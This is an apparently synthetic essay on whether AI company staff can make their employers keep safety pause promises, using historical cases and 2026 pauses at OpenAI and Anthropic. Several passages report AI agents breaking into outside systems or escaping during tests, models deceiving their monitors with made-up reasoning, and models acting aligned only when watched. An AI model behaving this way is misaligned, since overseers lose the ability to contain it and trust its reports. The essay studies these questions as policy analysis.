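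More people might have signed if they had been free to. Military authorities stopped the petition from circulating at Oak Ridge, and Oppenheimer talked the physicist Edward Teller out of circulating it at Los Alamos. The National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Leo Szilard's Fight to Stop the Bomb* (2016) points out that secrecy also kept many workers from knowing they were building a bomb.

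Colleagues pressed Szilard to use official channels, so he gave the petition to Compton on 19 July. Compton passed it to Colonel Kenneth Nichols, who passed it to Groves. It reached Stimson's office on 1 August, five days before the United States bombed Hiroshima, and Stimson's assistant put it in a secret file. In a memo the following year, an army captain explained that officials had seen "no useful purpose" in sending it to the White House. The government had already decided to use the bomb, he wrote, and scientists had been able to express their views through the panel.

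### What the Chicago scientists wanted

The Chicago laboratory also polled its scientists in July 1945. In *Poll Results of the Chicago Scientists*, Daniels (1945) reported 150 votes from about two-thirds of the academic staff in the divisions polled.

| Option | Share of votes |
|---|---|
| Use the bomb in whatever way is militarily most effective | 15% |
| Give a military demonstration in Japan, then a chance to surrender before full use | 46% |
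| Give a demonstration in the United States with Japanese observers, then a chance to surrender | 26% |
| Demonstrate the bomb publicly but don't use it militarily | 11% |
| Keep it secret and don't use it in this war | 2% |

Nichols added the first two rows and concluded that 61% favoured using the bomb against Japan in a military setting. But the second and third rows together show that 72% wanted a demonstration and a chance for Japan to surrender first. Both totals include the second row, so the disagreement is about what those voters understood by a "military demonstration".

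The signers suffered for signing, though it is hard to say how much. In early July 1945, Groves wrote to Winston Churchill's science adviser, looking for something to use against Szilard, but found nothing that worked (Groves 1945, *Groves Seeks Evidence against Szilard*). Officials later drew up lists that classed the signers as "Important" or "Not Important", often with the date they had left the project. Few signers kept working in the weapons industry. Many couldn't get security clearance, and others didn't want to build nuclear weapons.

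The signers didn't threaten to stop work, and by July 1945 such a threat would have achieved little, because the Chicago laboratory had finished most of its work on the bomb. A walkout in 1943 could have done far more damage to the project, but hardly any of the scientists would have joined it, because they still feared a German bomb.

AI researchers could face the same mismatch if many of them become convinced of the danger only once AI systems can do their work.

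### The Challenger launch

On the evening of 27 January 1986, engineers at Morton Thiokol tried to stop the next morning's launch of the space shuttle Challenger. Thiokol made the shuttle's booster rockets, in sections sealed with rubber rings called O-rings. The engineers had found that hot gas sometimes leaked past the first ring and that the rubber stiffened in the cold. One of them, Roger Boisjoly, had warned in a memo six months earlier that the problem could kill the crew.

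The Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident found that NASA had put a formal constraint on further launches in July 1985 because of damage to the boosters' O-rings. The constraint should have forced a decision, but Lawrence Mulloy, the manager responsible for the boosters, waived it for six flights in a row. The senior officials who approved launches did not know about the constraint or the waivers. Repeated exceptions could similarly make an AI company's promise to pause ineffective.

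The forecast temperatures were far below those of any earlier launch. In a conference call with NASA, Thiokol's engineers recommended waiting until the rings were at least 53 degrees Fahrenheit (12°C), the lowest temperature at which the shuttle had flown. George Hardy, a NASA official, said he was "appalled" by this advice but would not launch against it. Thiokol could therefore have prevented the launch by sticking to its recommendation.

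Thiokol's managers asked for five minutes to confer privately and took about thirty. The engineers Boisjoly and Arnold Thompson argued against launching until they saw that nobody was listening. Then a senior manager, Jerry Mason, told the head of engineering, Robert Lund, to take off his engineering hat and put on his management hat. Lund and three other managers approved the launch. Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after lift-off, killing all seven people aboard.

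Thiokol's $800 million contract with NASA was up for renewal that year, and the company faced a $10 million penalty if its boosters delayed a launch, according to Michigan Public's *40 years after Challenger* (2026). The commission concluded that Thiokol's managers had reversed their advice to accommodate a major customer.

Another reason, Lund testified, was that Thiokol had always had to show NASA that its boosters were ready to fly, but that evening he felt he had to prove that they would fail. The engineers couldn't prove this, especially because gas had also leaked on a launch at 75 degrees. A safety framework can keep AI company staff from having to prove in the same way that a model is dangerous. It can state in advance that training stays paused unless the company can show that its safeguards work.

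The engineers' objections also reached no one above the middle managers on the call. When the call resumed, a NASA manager asked whether anyone disagreed with the new recommendation, and nobody spoke. Brian Russell, one of the engineers, still regrets his silence. Four top NASA officials, including the launch director, later testified that they had not known of Thiokol's objections. The commission thought it highly unlikely that these officials would have launched if they had known all the facts.

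Even Boisjoly accepted that managers had the right to overrule him. He told the commission that he had said all he could and saw no point in going further. None of the engineers seems to have threatened to resign, and they had little time to organise anything with the launch only hours away.

### What happened to the Thiokol engineers

Because Boisjoly told the commission what had happened, colleagues and managers shunned him and the company took him off space work, according to UMass Lowell's *Roger Boisjoly ’60 Warned NASA of Potential Danger to the Space Shuttle*. He became depressed and took medical leave. He later spent 17 years as a forensic engineer and lecturer on engineering ethics. He said NASA had tried to blackball him from the industry.

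Accounts differ on his colleague Allan McDonald, who had refused to sign the launch approval and then revealed the dispute to the commission. The Los Angeles Times' *Roger Boisjoly dies at 73; engineer tried to halt Challenger launch* (2012) reports that McDonald's career was over. In Michigan Public's fuller account, Thiokol demoted him but relented when members of Congress vowed that it would never get another NASA contract if it punished the engineers. It then put him in charge of redesigning the joints. Congress could protect him because it had power over Thiokol's largest customer. A frontier developer that sells mostly to private businesses would have less to fear from such a threat.

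NASA changed its procedures so that contractors' objections would reach the people who decide on a launch. Seventeen years later the shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth, and investigators again blamed barriers that had kept safety concerns from reaching decision-makers. A formal way to raise objections with senior decision-makers is therefore useful, but it can fail if managers discourage people from using it.

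### David Parnas and missile defence

In 1985 the software engineer David Parnas was serving on a panel that advised the US government on computing for the Strategic Defense Initiative, President Reagan's plan for a shield against nuclear missiles. He resigned that June and published a set of short papers explaining why he thought the software could never be trustworthy. It would have to work the first time, in a nuclear war, and nobody could test it under realistic conditions beforehand.

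He gave up a consulting fee of $1,000 a day, but he could easily afford to leave because he had a university post. He had also advised the US Navy for years, so it was hard to dismiss him as an opponent of all military work. He later wrote that people who shared his doubts about the software had told him the government would spend the money anyway, so they might as well put it to good use. AI company staff make a similar argument when they keep building AI because a rival would do so anyway.

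The panel continued without Parnas and concluded that suitable software was feasible if the system had the right design. The programme went on until 1993, when the Clinton administration replaced it with more limited plans after the Soviet Union collapsed. Parnas's resignation did more to inform outsiders than to slow the project. He helped make software a central issue in the public debate, and in 1988 Congress's technology advisers warned that the system might well fail catastrophically the first time anyone used it.

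### Project Maven and Google's AI principles

Google's staff got much more of what they asked for in 2018, when the company was helping the Pentagon use AI to analyse drone footage under Project Maven. Nearly 4,000 employees signed a petition asking Google to cancel the contract at once and adopt a policy against future military work, according to Gizmodo (2018). They were fewer than 5% of the roughly 85,000 people Google's parent company then employed. Silicon Republic's *Google staff resign in protest of continuing military collaboration* reports that close to a dozen employees resigned.

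On 1 June Diane Greene, who ran Google's cloud business, told staff that the company would not renew the contract (Common Dreams, 2018). The Intercept (2018) reported that work would continue until March 2019 and that Google had not promised to refuse other military AI contracts. Later that month the company published principles that ruled out AI for weapons and for surveillance that violated international norms, but allowed military work in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

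| What staff asked for | What they got |
|---|---|
| Immediate cancellation | No renewal, with work continuing for about nine more months |
| A policy against future military work | A ban on weapons and some surveillance, which Google dropped in 2025 |

The ban lasted less than seven years. When Google removed it in February 2025, Demis Hassabis and another executive, James Manyika, cited global competition over AI and argued that democracies should lead. After Google signed its classified Pentagon deal in 2026, Nolan (2026) judged in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts* that employees' leverage now appeared limited.

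Maven shows that a small share of a workforce can change a company's decision when engineers are in demand and the contract is tiny compared with the company's revenue. But such a win may not last. Google's ban, like Anthropic's original pause promise, was a policy that the company could rewrite once it found the policy too burdensome. Many of the people who had fought for the ban had probably left by then.

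### The engines at East Kilbride

Workers at a Rolls-Royce factory in East Kilbride, Scotland, held up the repair of Chilean air force jet engines for four years without resigning. In March 1974 the engine inspector Bob Fulton found that the engines, from Hawker Hunter jets, had arrived at the factory. Hunters had bombed the presidential palace in Santiago during a military coup six months earlier. Fulton refused to work on the engines, and his colleagues joined him.

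The engines sat at the factory until 1978, when lorries took them away one night. It is less clear how many Chilean aircraft the boycott grounded.

The workers knew whose engines they were, largely agreed about the coup and belonged to a strong union. Few other places could have done the repairs. The workers kept doing the rest of their jobs, so Rolls-Royce would have risked a much larger dispute by firing them over one customer's engines. AI researchers who refused to help with a single training run would be using the same tactic, but US law usually wouldn't protect them. Their refusal would also cost the company far more if the run was for its next main model.

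### Comparing the cases

The table applies the four questions about staff power to each case.

| Case | Did staff know? | Did they agree? | Could they afford to act? | Would losing them hurt? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rotblat, 1944 | Yes | Almost nobody joined him | Yes, though he lost his papers | Not much | The project continued |
| Chicago scientists, 1945 | Many did, but secrecy kept others ignorant | Most wanted a demonstration first | At some risk to their careers | Little by that stage | Truman didn't see the petition before Hiroshima |
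| Thiokol engineers, 1986 | Yes | Yes, among those who spoke | At considerable risk | Probably, but not before the launch | Managers overruled them |
| Parnas, 1985 | Yes | Some shared his doubts but stayed | Yes | No | The programme continued |
| Google staff, 2018 | Yes | Thousands did | Yes, in a strong job market | Yes | Google let the contract end |
| East Kilbride workers, 1974 | Yes | Largely | Yes, with union backing | Yes | The engines sat unrepaired for four years |

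Staff got their way in the two cases where all four answers were favourable. This fits the idea that one unfavourable answer can be enough for staff to fail, but six cases are far too few to test it. Anyone filling in the table also already knows the results, which makes it tempting to decide that staff had leverage wherever they won.

In the two successful cases, one employer gave up a contract and the other gave up a repair job. None of the six cases shows staff forcing an organisation to stop its main project for months, as a frontier developer would have to do in a long pause.

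### The successes nobody records

Disasters are much better documented than successful efforts to prevent them. NASA had already delayed Challenger's launch five times, and few people remember why. If Thiokol's managers had backed their engineers, the shuttle would have flown on a warmer day, and nobody would have known that the delay had saved seven lives. No commission would have investigated the launch decision, and Boisjoly, one of the engineers who objected, would be unknown.

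Suppose engineers raise 100 serious objections and managers accept 60 of them. Of the 40 they reject, two end in disaster. A historian who finds only the two disasters and one accepted objection might conclude that managers ignore their engineers two times out of three, when they did so 40% of the time. The historian would also miss the 38 rejected objections that led to no disaster, including any in which the engineers were wrong.

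AI companies probably have similar gaps in their records. If a researcher persuades a manager to postpone a training run by a week, the only record may be a changed date in a calendar. Companies could learn a lot by logging every safety objection and the response to it, and letting an outside evaluator read the log.

The cases were also chosen because somebody tried to stop a project, so they underrepresent staff who wanted to go ahead and can't show whether staff more often support a halt or resist one. Rotblat's impression was that most of his colleagues were content to continue, which suggests that such histories leave out many people.

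The Szilard petition and the Thiokol engineers' advice both had to pass through people who wanted the project to go ahead, and neither got past them. Staff who want to enforce a pause promise therefore need a direct route to whoever makes the final decision, and they need to use it early, while the company still depends on their work. Even then, they would be asking for much more than Thiokol's engineers, who in their first call with NASA on 27 January suggested waiting only until noon or the afternoon of the next day.

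## What staff did when AI companies' safety promises were tested

Since 2023, OpenAI and Anthropic have repeatedly had to decide what they would give up by keeping a safety promise, and whether to keep it. In the four cases below, staff argued, resigned, helped rewrite a promise and talked to reporters. No group seems to have publicly threatened to leave together, as OpenAI's staff did after its board fired Sam Altman.

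### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI set up a Superalignment team, led by Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike, to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. The company promised the team 20% of the computing power it had secured by that month. Like a promise to pause, this required OpenAI to give up some progress for safety, and outsiders couldn't check whether it had.

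Chips were scarce, and any the team used were unavailable for training the next model or running ChatGPT. In May 2024 Fortune reported, citing about half a dozen people familiar with the team's work, that the team had never received anything close to 20% and that leaders had repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

The wording let OpenAI keep its promise with far fewer chips than "20% for safety" suggests. If it had, for example, 100,000 chips in July 2023 and 1,000,000 a few years later, the literal promise would give the team 20,000 chips, only 2% of the later total. Someone who remembered it as "20% for safety" would expect 200,000.

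Leike resigned in May 2024. He wrote that he had disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities for some time, and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. Under OpenAI's exit terms at the time, people who criticised the company could still lose their vested shares. Sutskever left the same week but said he was confident that OpenAI would build safe AI, so his departure is poor evidence of a protest over the promise.

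OpenAI broke up the team within days and moved its remaining members to other groups. When US senators asked that summer about the 20%, OpenAI replied that the promise had always covered safety work across the company. That claim is hard to test without knowing what OpenAI counts as safety work.

Leike made the shortfall public when he resigned, but this did not visibly fix it, and the team lost the person best placed to keep asking for chips. It isn't publicly known whether he had warned OpenAI's leaders that he would leave. If he had, they decided they could manage without him; otherwise, they never had to weigh losing him against the cost of the chips.

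### Anthropic drops its promise to pause alone

In February 2026 Anthropic dropped its general commitment to pause training if its safety measures fell behind its models. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that unilateral commitments no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". The company argued in its new policy, quoted by PC Gamer, that if careful developers paused, those with the weakest protections would set the pace. The company also promised to publish safety roadmaps and risk reports, and it separated what it would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do.

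This is the clearest case in this section of staff bringing about a change. The employee who led the rewrite had argued for it for about a year and publicly defended it afterwards. Most of the public objections came from outsiders.

Nobody seems to have publicly resigned over the revision. According to Axios' *AI insiders are sounding the alarm* (2026), one Anthropic researcher announced on 9 February that he was leaving, partly to write poetry, but the company didn't announce the new policy until later that month. He may have known it was coming, though nothing public connects the two. Zarkesh, who quit around August, objected to Anthropic's whole direction. Jacob Coxon can't have left over the change, because he joined a few months after it.

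Many employees may have stayed quiet because they agreed with Kaplan or trusted the colleague who wrote the new text. A company that rewrites its promise before the conditions are met doesn't break it, so those who disagreed had no forbidden training run to refuse and no skipped test to report. To defend the old promise, they would have had to threaten to leave over a change to a document.

Job applicants could in theory have punished Anthropic instead. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes asking recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down why. Once a few have done so, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, likes this approach but worries that some candidates name a practice only to show that they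 would fit in.

If applicants have this much influence, Anthropic should have found hiring harder after it dropped its pause promise, yet it employed about 5,300 people by November. Perhaps few candidates cared about that promise, and those who did may have found that no rival offered a stronger one.

### What the companies paused in summer 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their AI agents had entered outside computer systems during tests. Huamani (2026), in *‘Gambling with our lives’*, reports that both companies paused some evaluations. OpenAI later paused some training too, which Axios reported as a pause in parts of its frontier-model development.

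| Announced | Company | What stopped | For how long |
|---|---|---|---|
| July | OpenAI and Anthropic | Some evaluations | While they added monitoring and guardrails |
| Early August | OpenAI | Some internal work on its Astra model | While it tightened safeguards |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Reinforcement learning on the latest models meant for release | Two weeks |
| 18 August | OpenAI | Its largest planned reinforcement learning run | Longer, with no end date given |
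| Late September | OpenAI | Training of its latest models | Until it was confident that it had additional safeguards |

OpenAI's August pauses probably overlapped. The Straits Times' *OpenAI pauses AI model work amid cyber concerns* (2026) described the first as a pause in some internal work, and OpenAI gave details of the two-week halt ten days later. Other research and product work continued throughout. Anthropic did not match the training halt. According to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026), Anthropic said on 14 August it would not need to pause its most capable models if it followed the safeguards in its 186-page report.

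*OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (Forlini, 2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pause development of a model that reached the Critical threshold, so that it had time to work out further safeguards. OpenAI judged that Astra had reached the threshold for cybersecurity. It paused some work, added safeguards and then resumed. This is roughly what the framework required, although a strict reader might have expected all work on the model to stop.

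Keeping the promise was expensive at a bad time for OpenAI. The new monitoring would add about 20% to the computing cost of the work it covered. The Chinese financial news outlet Yicai relayed reports that investors were disappointed with OpenAI's growth. Its revenue had risen 18% in a quarter to $6.7 billion, while Anthropic's was above $11.5 billion. The people running the monitoring didn't have to ask for chips project by project, as the Superalignment team had, because OpenAI made the monitoring a condition of going ahead with the larger runs.

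The delay to products was short. Altman said that OpenAI still expected to release new models soon and that the hold would affect later ones. On 1 September the company said it would soon release Astra broadly but would at first limit its strongest cybersecurity abilities to trusted testers (Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026)). It did so two days later.

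### Who pressed OpenAI to stop

OpenAI's executives said the models' behavior had persuaded them. Altman told Alex Heath in an interview that the most powerful models were showing "various degrees of misalignment" and improving faster than expected, and that no single incident had led to the decision. OpenAI also told reporters that the Hugging Face attack had made the safeguards more urgent, but that they were not a direct reaction to it.

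The Deep View's *OpenAI slows the frontier to regain control* praised OpenAI for listening to the employees who had signed the July letter on pacing AI. The newsletter inferred that OpenAI had listened to them, and the letter had asked the US government, not OpenAI, to act.

Andrew Freedman, who runs the AI safety nonprofit Fathom, argued that more OpenAI researchers would have left if there had been no pause. The company had recently lost its head of ethics, its head of safety systems, its chief futurist and a former leader of its safety teams. Freedman's claim is plausible, but he doesn't work at OpenAI, and Axios gave no reasons for the four departures.

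At a company meeting reported in September, Altman talked with staff about coordinating a voluntary pause with rivals, according to *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* (Siddiqui, 2026). The meeting followed resignations and widely read warnings from former researchers, but also the summer's security incidents. OpenAI was also so short of computing power that it had stopped accepting new subscribers to its $200 ChatGPT plan. The incidents and the shortage together would have given Altman reason to talk about slowing down even if no one had resigned.

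The evidence is better for a smaller decision later that month. *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns* (Beaumont, 2026) reports that on 28 September OpenAI delayed the release of GPT-6.1 Astra because its researchers had raised security concerns. Saachi Jain, the new head of safety systems, said that the model "didn't quite meet the bar". It had become more persistent at finishing tasks, and OpenAI had to balance this against the risk that it would do things nobody had authorised.

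In this case employees seem to have stopped a release just by doing their jobs, without threatening anyone. Their advice was probably easier to accept than it would have been in the spring, because OpenAI had halted training the week before and its president was due at a White House event on AI the next day. The delay also applied to one version of a model whose predecessor was already on sale, so OpenAI gave up much less than it would have in a long halt to training.

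Staff probably supplied much of the evidence that led to the summer's stops, since someone had to test Astra and examine the logs. It is much less clear whether fear of losing staff changed the decision. OpenAI's leaders could have paused because of the evidence, because they expected resignations, or because regulators and customers were watching, and they would have made much the same announcement in each case.

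Yicai reports that some people suspected the pause OpenAI announced in August was marketing, and that companies might start citing safety when a training run had simply gone badly. Employees working on the run could tell whether safety was the real reason, which outsiders can't easily do.

OpenAI also said in August that it was rewriting the Preparedness Framework, much of which dated from 2023. The new version could be stricter, since OpenAI now knows far more about what its models do, or it could drop the commitment that had just forced the company to stop. Safety staff may have more influence over the new wording than they would over a decision to break the old rules, as the employee who rewrote Anthropic's policy did.

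### Amodei's promise to take as long as necessary

Amodei had argued for slowing down since September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote that AI had begun to speed up its own development, and that a more capable group of agents as badly aligned as OpenAI's could do catastrophic damage. He thought a pause had made little sense in 2023, when models were too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, but that an extra year or two now could greatly reduce the risk. By "pacing" he meant giving companies enough time to make their models safe and letting outsiders confirm it, and he said explicitly that this did not mean halting training.

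Evan Hubinger publicly agreed that development was quickly becoming too fast to keep safe. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, was more suspicious, noting that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. A leading company has less to lose if everyone slows down together.

After Anthropic's listing in November, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary with both training and release. Within a week, Axios reported that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies' most powerful unreleased models could be released safely.

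### The November dispute over unreleased models

For *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, Mills (2026) spoke to people inside and outside the companies. They said the models were difficult or impossible to contain in internal tests, and some models hid their reasoning or gave the people monitoring them a harmless, made-up version of it. Researchers disagreed about whether anyone could fix this. Some wanted to keep future frontier models inside the companies, and others wanted to stop training new ones.

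Several employees thought executives no longer understood how serious the risks were. The report is good evidence that a dispute existed, but not of how many people were on each side, because its two dozen or so sources would have made up well under 1% of the two workforces even if all of them had been employees.

Some Anthropic staff seem less inclined to support a slowdown. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*, cites an earlier Axios report that some employees had come to expect humanity to hand authority safely to superintelligent systems rather than fight to keep control. Amodei rejected that idea and disputed the reporting. If the report was right, a chief executive who wanted to slow down might face opposition from those employees as well as pressure from those worried about safety.

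The proposal to keep models internal would settle whether to release them but not whether to train them. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that "keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe", and that the company might slow down or hold back even if that hurt the company. Employees would matter more as witnesses if the strongest models never went on sale, because customers and independent researchers could no longer test them. Outside evaluators could do some of that testing if the companies gave them enough access.

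### The six-week delay

On 30 November Amodei announced that Anthropic had postponed pretraining its next model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks. He wrote that the company first wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment. Rojas (2026), in *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January*, adds that Anthropic moved more than 100 technical employees from pretraining, reinforcement learning and inference (running finished models) to work that included alignment. The delay did not affect models already on sale.

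The employees had spoken to Axios six days earlier, but Anthropic's spokesperson mentioned a pretraining delay in the same report, so the decision came before the story. The story may still have encouraged Amodei to give more details. The internal arguments Mills described could also have influenced the decision itself, since they had presumably been going on for some time. Amodei said only that the delay was proactive and that no incident had prompted it.

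*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes Amodei calling six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. At the invented $500 million a month used earlier, a six-week pause would cost about $0.7 billion. That is less than the $0.9 billion expected loss from staff in the first worked example, so staff could enforce a pause of this length with a fairly weak threat. No public evidence suggests that anyone made such a threat.

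Anthropic argued in February that it should not bind itself to pause alone, but in November it delayed alone. This was consistent, because Kaplan had objected to commitments and the delay was voluntary. But a voluntary delay gives staff little to enforce. Amodei did not publish the standard that alignment and security must meet before pretraining starts, so an employee who thinks in January that the company is not ready will have trouble proving it broke its word.

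He also announced a more precise rule. After training a model that advances the frontier, Anthropic will wait 14 days before using it for research to make future models more capable. Many employees could check this by comparing two dates. However, two weeks is a small sacrifice, and Anthropic calls the rule experimental and will decide which models advance the frontier.

Amodei makes a much larger promise in brackets in the same essay. He rejects a general pause partly because he believes that AI can be built safely, and adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This promise to pause depends only on what Anthropic believes. Wright reports that Daniel Selsam, a researcher at OpenAI, warned in September that models increasingly detect when people are watching them and "will increasingly seem aligned even when they are not". If he is right, leaders could sincerely believe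 that their models are safe when many of their researchers no longer do, and those researchers would have no broken promise to report.

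## How a company could keep its staff through a pause

Anthropic's shares jumped on the news of its six-week delay, Nolan reported in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (2026). Investors may have been reacting to something else, but employees evidently didn't lose money that day. A delay of at least six months would probably worry staff much more. Most proposals for keeping them through one come from *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly* and reader comments on it.

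### Pay that survives a pause

One reader thought a company should pay staff mainly in cash, which keeps its value if capabilities work stops. But the company needs enough cash to do this, applicants who expect it to grow may prefer a rival that offers shares, and staff paid in cash can leave more easily.

A company could instead keep paying in shares and promise to make up part of any fall in their value during a declared pause. The promise costs nothing unless there is a pause, but then the company owes the money just as its growth stops, and it has to work out how much of the fall the pause caused.

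Another reader suggested buying back shares that employees already own. At Anthropic this would be very expensive. According to Ortutay (2026), in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, its staff reportedly hold $232 billion in equity, and its stock market listing raised $81 billion. Buying a tenth of the staff's holdings would use more than a quarter of the money raised.

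A buyback also has to happen well before anyone expects a pause. If leaders bought back shares a week before announcing one, the other shareholders would have overpaid, and employees who sold knowing about the plan might have broken insider trading law. Once Anthropic's lock-up ends, its employees can sell on the open market, so buybacks are more useful at private companies.

Retention bonuses, which reward people for staying until a certain date, are simpler. A bonus due when the pause ends gives staff a reason to want the pause to end quickly, while a bonus for every month of the pause gives them a reason to prolong it. A fixed calendar date avoids both problems. But any retention bonus discourages supporters of the pause from resigning if the company breaks its promise to pause. The company could fix this by letting anyone who leaves over a proven breach keep the bonus.

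The essay also proposes paid leave, for several years if necessary. This keeps unhappy researchers from joining rivals, and the company doesn't have to invent work for them, but their skills may go out of date. One reader called it "a risky and ultimately defeatist move" for a company to spend its savings this way while losing its lead, since each advance in AI probably costs more than the one before.

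### Other work to do

Moving capabilities staff to safety work costs less than paying them to stay at home, and Anthropic has some experience doing this. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) attributed that summer's incidents to poor operational security as well as to the models' behavior. Capabilities engineers can help with security without retraining as alignment researchers.

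The November delay was a better test, because the 100 or more people who moved included staff from pretraining and reinforcement learning. It was still an easy test, since they could expect pretraining to start in January and smaller internal research projects continued (AiSeek, *Anthropic pushes next model’s pre-training from November to January*, 2026, summarising other outlets' reports).

Some people doubt that a frontier developer is a good place for safety research. In the discussion of *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab*, one participant argued that a paused company would still have a culture of scaling and staff who could become very rich by pushing ahead, and that many of them should leave for organisations better suited to safety research. Another replied that nobody is better placed than these staff to make progress, because they have the expertise and a few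 months' head start with the most capable models. If the first participant is right, a company that keeps all its researchers stops them from helping a rival but may not get much good safety work from them.

Researchers might also continue capabilities work under another name. Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define “capabilities activities” for the purpose of pacing?*, propose a definition meant to work even if companies relabel their projects. They would rather count some harmless work as capabilities work than miss real capabilities work. But their aim is to limit computing power, so they are not much concerned with how the definition classifies work that uses very little of it. A company would need a separate rule for researchers who test new training methods on small models. It could, for example, require everyone it moves to safety work to publish their results, which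 would remove most of the advantage of doing secret capabilities research.

Product work is the other option. The discussion of *Some thoughts on what would make me endorse an AGI lab* mentions better products built on existing models, and narrow systems such as protein-folding predictors or self-driving cars. Such work would probably suit people who joined to build things, and it could bring in revenue. But research on narrow systems can produce methods that help build general ones.

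### Planning and rehearsing

In its original RSP of 2023, Anthropic promised to manage its "plans and finances to support a pause in model training" if one proved necessary. It would use the time to put the missing safeguards in place, and customers would keep the models they already had. The promise included nothing about what would happen to staff. A commenter on *Employee Incentives Make AGI Lab Pauses More Costly*, apparently an Anthropic employee, wrote that people there had discussed what they would do and expected a stressful time.

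The October 2024 version of Anthropic's policy promised exercises to prepare for incidents, including a pause in training. In February 2026 the company dropped the general commitment to pause that these preparations were meant to support. It would still need money and a staffing plan for the narrower delays it continues to promise.

The essay suggests warning staff if a pause is likely within the next year. To estimate the chances, a company could run an internal prediction market, in which employees bet on whether a pause will begin by a certain date. Leaders could also agree the triggers with staff in advance, perhaps starting with a survey like the one proposed in *Could Frontier AI Researchers Collectively Slow the Race?*

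Early warning has drawbacks. It gives opponents of the pause time to find other jobs, or to rush through a training run before the pause begins. At a listed company, a credible forecast of a pause could also be inside information, so employees who had seen it might not be allowed to sell their shares. Employees who help decide whether a model has crossed a threshold also shouldn't bet on that decision.

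One of the essay's readers suggested giving every employee a "pause role", a team they would expect to join if training stopped. The main difficulty, which the same reader noted, is that the work needed depends on the cause of the pause. A company worried about theft of its model needs security engineers, while one whose models hide their reasoning needs people to build better monitoring. Each employee might therefore need two or three pause roles.

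A company could test these plans by rehearsing them. If 1,500 capabilities staff each cost $600,000 a year in salary and benefits, one week in their pause roles would cost about $17 million. Stopping all training for that week would add about $115 million in delay costs, at the invented rate of $500 million a month used earlier. Leaders would learn who had nothing to do and which managers quietly kept their old projects going. They would learn much less about who would quit, because almost anyone can put up with a pause that lasts only a week.

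OpenAI's halts in 2026 were unplanned, but they suggest how a pause could affect staff. According to Beijing Business Today, the September halt covered the testing of its latest models as well as their training, so some safety staff probably had to stop work too. OpenAI also said it would not restart the run in which an agent had escaped, so some researchers lost work they had already done. Kahn reported in *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (2026) that this second halt was necessary because the security upgrades OpenAI made after the Hugging Face attack had proved insufficient. A plan that assumes one pause with a clear end may not help staff much if they go back to work and have to stop again a few weeks later.

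### Irving's conditional pause

Geoffrey Irving was a safety researcher at OpenAI and Google DeepMind and then chief scientist of the UK AI Security Institute. In November 2026 he set out a design for a unilateral pause that deals with several of these problems together.

In Irving's version, one frontier developer announces that it has stopped capabilities research, either just its frontier training runs or small-scale research as well. The company defines the pause in terms of its existing teams and projects, which is much less disruptive than following a definition that has to fit every company. It offers to adapt the definition later so that others can join. It moves its capabilities staff to alignment and product work instead of firing them. If its pause doesn't lead others to do the same, the company resumes training.

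The design addresses employees' fear of losing their jobs and much of their fear that a careless rival will take the lead. A company that is three months ahead could wait two months for rivals to follow and still be ahead when it resumes. Staff who worry about rivals could therefore accept a trial pause shorter than the company's lead, even if they would oppose an open-ended one.

But rivals who know the deadline can wait for it to pass. It may also be hard to tell whether they have paused too. If a competitor halts one training run for two weeks, employees will disagree about whether that is a pause or a publicity stunt. Irving himself argues that companies rarely act on ambiguous evidence about how others will respond. He is objecting to pauses that begin only once others agree, but a company deciding whether to resume would face much the same problem.

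The design does not protect the value of staff's shares, although a short trial should cost them less than a long pause. Someone who thinks AI's benefits are urgent would still object to delaying the next model. Supporters of a pause may have a new objection, because the company can keep its word and still resume training before solving the safety problem.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, also wants to pause first and negotiate afterwards, and to resume as slowly as possible only if China seems determined to race whatever happens. But he thinks that making the risk very small would take many years. Moving staff to other teams for two months is mostly a management problem, but if the pause lasted several years, many of them would have to accept that they had changed careers.

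Company leaders have shown little interest in going first. In remarks published by Reed, Irving complained that chief executives "only want to do the non-unilateral things".

### What it would cost to keep 1,500 people for six months

The following example uses invented figures for staff and pay. It assumes that:

- The company has 1,500 capabilities staff, and all of them stay for the whole six months.
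- Each costs $600,000 a year in salary and benefits.
- Each receives a $500,000 retention bonus.
- Each holds $4 million of shares, vested and unvested. The share price falls by 30% and the company makes up the whole loss.

| Item | Per person | All 1,500 |
|---|---|---|
| Salary and benefits | $0.3 million | $450 million |
| Retention bonus | $0.5 million | $750 million |
| Compensation for the fall in shares | $1.2 million | $1.8 billion |
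| Total | $2 million | $3 billion |

Anthropic's revenue was reportedly above $11.5 billion a quarter in summer 2026. At that rate, the package would take about 13% of its revenue over six months, which would be $23 billion. For OpenAI, at $6.7 billion a quarter, the share would be about 22%. These are shares of revenue, not profit, and both companies spend heavily on chips. But a company that stopped training could use some of those chips to serve more customers, which would help pay for the package.

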